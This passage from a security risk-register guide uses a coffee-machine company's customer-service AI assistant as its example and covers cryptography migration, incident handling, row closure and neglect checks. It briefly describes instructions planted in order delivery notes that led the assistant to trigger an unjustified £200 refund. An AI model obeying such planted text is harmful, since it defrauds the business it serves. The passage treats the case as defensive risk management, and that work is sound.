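| Customer's browser to the website | A-01, A-04 | Elliptic-curve | Yes | The company |
| Assistant to the provider's model | A-01, A-04 | Elliptic-curve | Yes | The provider and the company |
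| Assistant to the refund tool | A-02 | RSA | Yes | The company |
| Order records in storage | A-01 | AES, with one secret key | No | The cloud provider |

The NSA's advice concerns public-key methods, but the stored records stay on the list so that the team will need only one search if a later notice names AES.

The team then asks what an attacker could do. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports an NSA warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. The team records this threat as T-10, which links V-08 to the order records in R-022 and the saved conversations in R-023. An attacker might also forge a proof of identity and pose as the assistant to request refunds. The team records this as T-11, which links V-08 to the refund money in R-024, where staff approval (C-02) and the daily report (C-04) would still apply. All three rows are provisional.

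A provisional row should lead to work that is worth doing whichever guess is right. The NSA's advice includes moving to version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and identifying equipment that nobody can update. Richard Horne of Britain's NCSC, quoted by Otto, advises organisations to find out their cloud provider's plans. The coffee-machine company can ask its provider today. If it uses a model directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, it can also record their target, which is to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

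The company also has good reasons not to rush. Soghoian argues that a hurried migration costs far more than a planned one and can take important systems down. The former NSA official Rob Joyce calls the matter a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. Most coffee orders will hardly interest anyone who decrypts them in ten years, so the company can reasonably follow its suppliers' timetables. A clinic with a similar assistant should move sooner, because patients' conversations stay sensitive for life.

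When officials name an algorithm, the team searches the register's new cryptography field for it. The team then confirms the provisional rows for places that use the algorithm and closes the others, citing the official notice as evidence. If the review date arrives with no news, the row's owner sets another date and records why. Without a review date, a provisional row could stay in the register for years after everyone has forgotten what it was about.

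### How incidents and test results return to the register

Suppose the daily report shows a £200 refund with no matching return. The team finds instructions in the order's delivery notes and sees that an employee approved the payment. It updates the register in four steps:

1. It matches the incident to R-010, the row for refunds through delivery notes, and attaches the incident report.
2. It compares the number of incidents so far this year with the range in the row, and changes the range if necessary.
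3. It records a failure against C-02. Staff approval also protects other rows, so the team checks those too.
4. It adds the text of the note to its attacks. TEST-02 is a fixed set, so the enlarged one gets a new number.

If no row fits an incident, the team adds a new row and asks why the register lacked it. These cases deserve the most attention because they show which threats the team's method missed.

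Teams can also use test results to update the register. AWS uses threat models to create automated tests and set the scope of penetration tests, and the results show whether the controls work. AWS also recommends a retrospective, in which the people involved discuss what to change before the next review. For example, if testers find three weaknesses in the refund tool that were not in the register, the team might invite the tool's developer to the next review.

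### When a row may be closed

A row can be closed when its threat, vulnerability or asset no longer exists in the system. The evidence should date from after the change and preferably come from someone other than the person who made the change. The row should also list what would reopen it. For instance, R-001 could be closed once C-01 is working and a tester has failed to retrieve another customer's order, and it would be reopened if anyone removed C-01.

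A control that only reduces a risk is not enough to close its entry in the register. Staff approval stops many bad refunds, but R-004 stays open because an employee can still approve one by mistake. If the refund tool checked the company's records, the team could mark V-02 as fixed and close R-004, along with R-009, R-010, R-015, R-018 and R-019.

If safety depends on how the model behaves, a test in which every attack fails is not enough to close a row. When none of *n* independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 2,000 failed attacks, it could be as high as about 0.15%. That may be acceptable, but the row should stay open and record the test.

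Managers sometimes accept a risk because fixing it would cost more than the harm it could cause. The row should then show the status "accepted", the job title of the person who accepted the risk, and a date for reconsidering the decision. Closing the row would hide the risk from anyone who later changes the system.

### Signs of neglect

The share of rows that a team has reviewed this year is an easy figure to report, but a person can mark 20 rows as reviewed in a minute without reading any. It is more useful to search for entries that should not exist in a register that people maintain:

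- open rows with no owner, or with an owner whose position no longer exists
- evidence past its expiry date
- controls that have been "planned" for longer than the company promised
- working controls that depend on the model, with no test since the last model change
- provisional rows past their review date
- databases or accounts in the cloud that are missing from the asset list
- incidents that matched no row.

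Some of these searches need only a short query. This one finds open rows that have no working control:

```sql
SELECT r.row_id
FROM register_rows AS r
WHERE r.status <> 'closed'
  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1
    FROM row_controls AS rc
    JOIN controls AS c ON c.control_id = rc.control_id
    WHERE rc.row_id = r.row_id
      AND c.status = 'working'
  )
ORDER BY r.row_id;
```

The coffee-machine company's register now has 24 rows, including R-013 and R-014, which the company closed after upgrading its gateway. The query returns 12 of the 22 open rows. Seven of those 12 are pending C-01, the database restriction that the team has listed as "planned" since the first version of the register.
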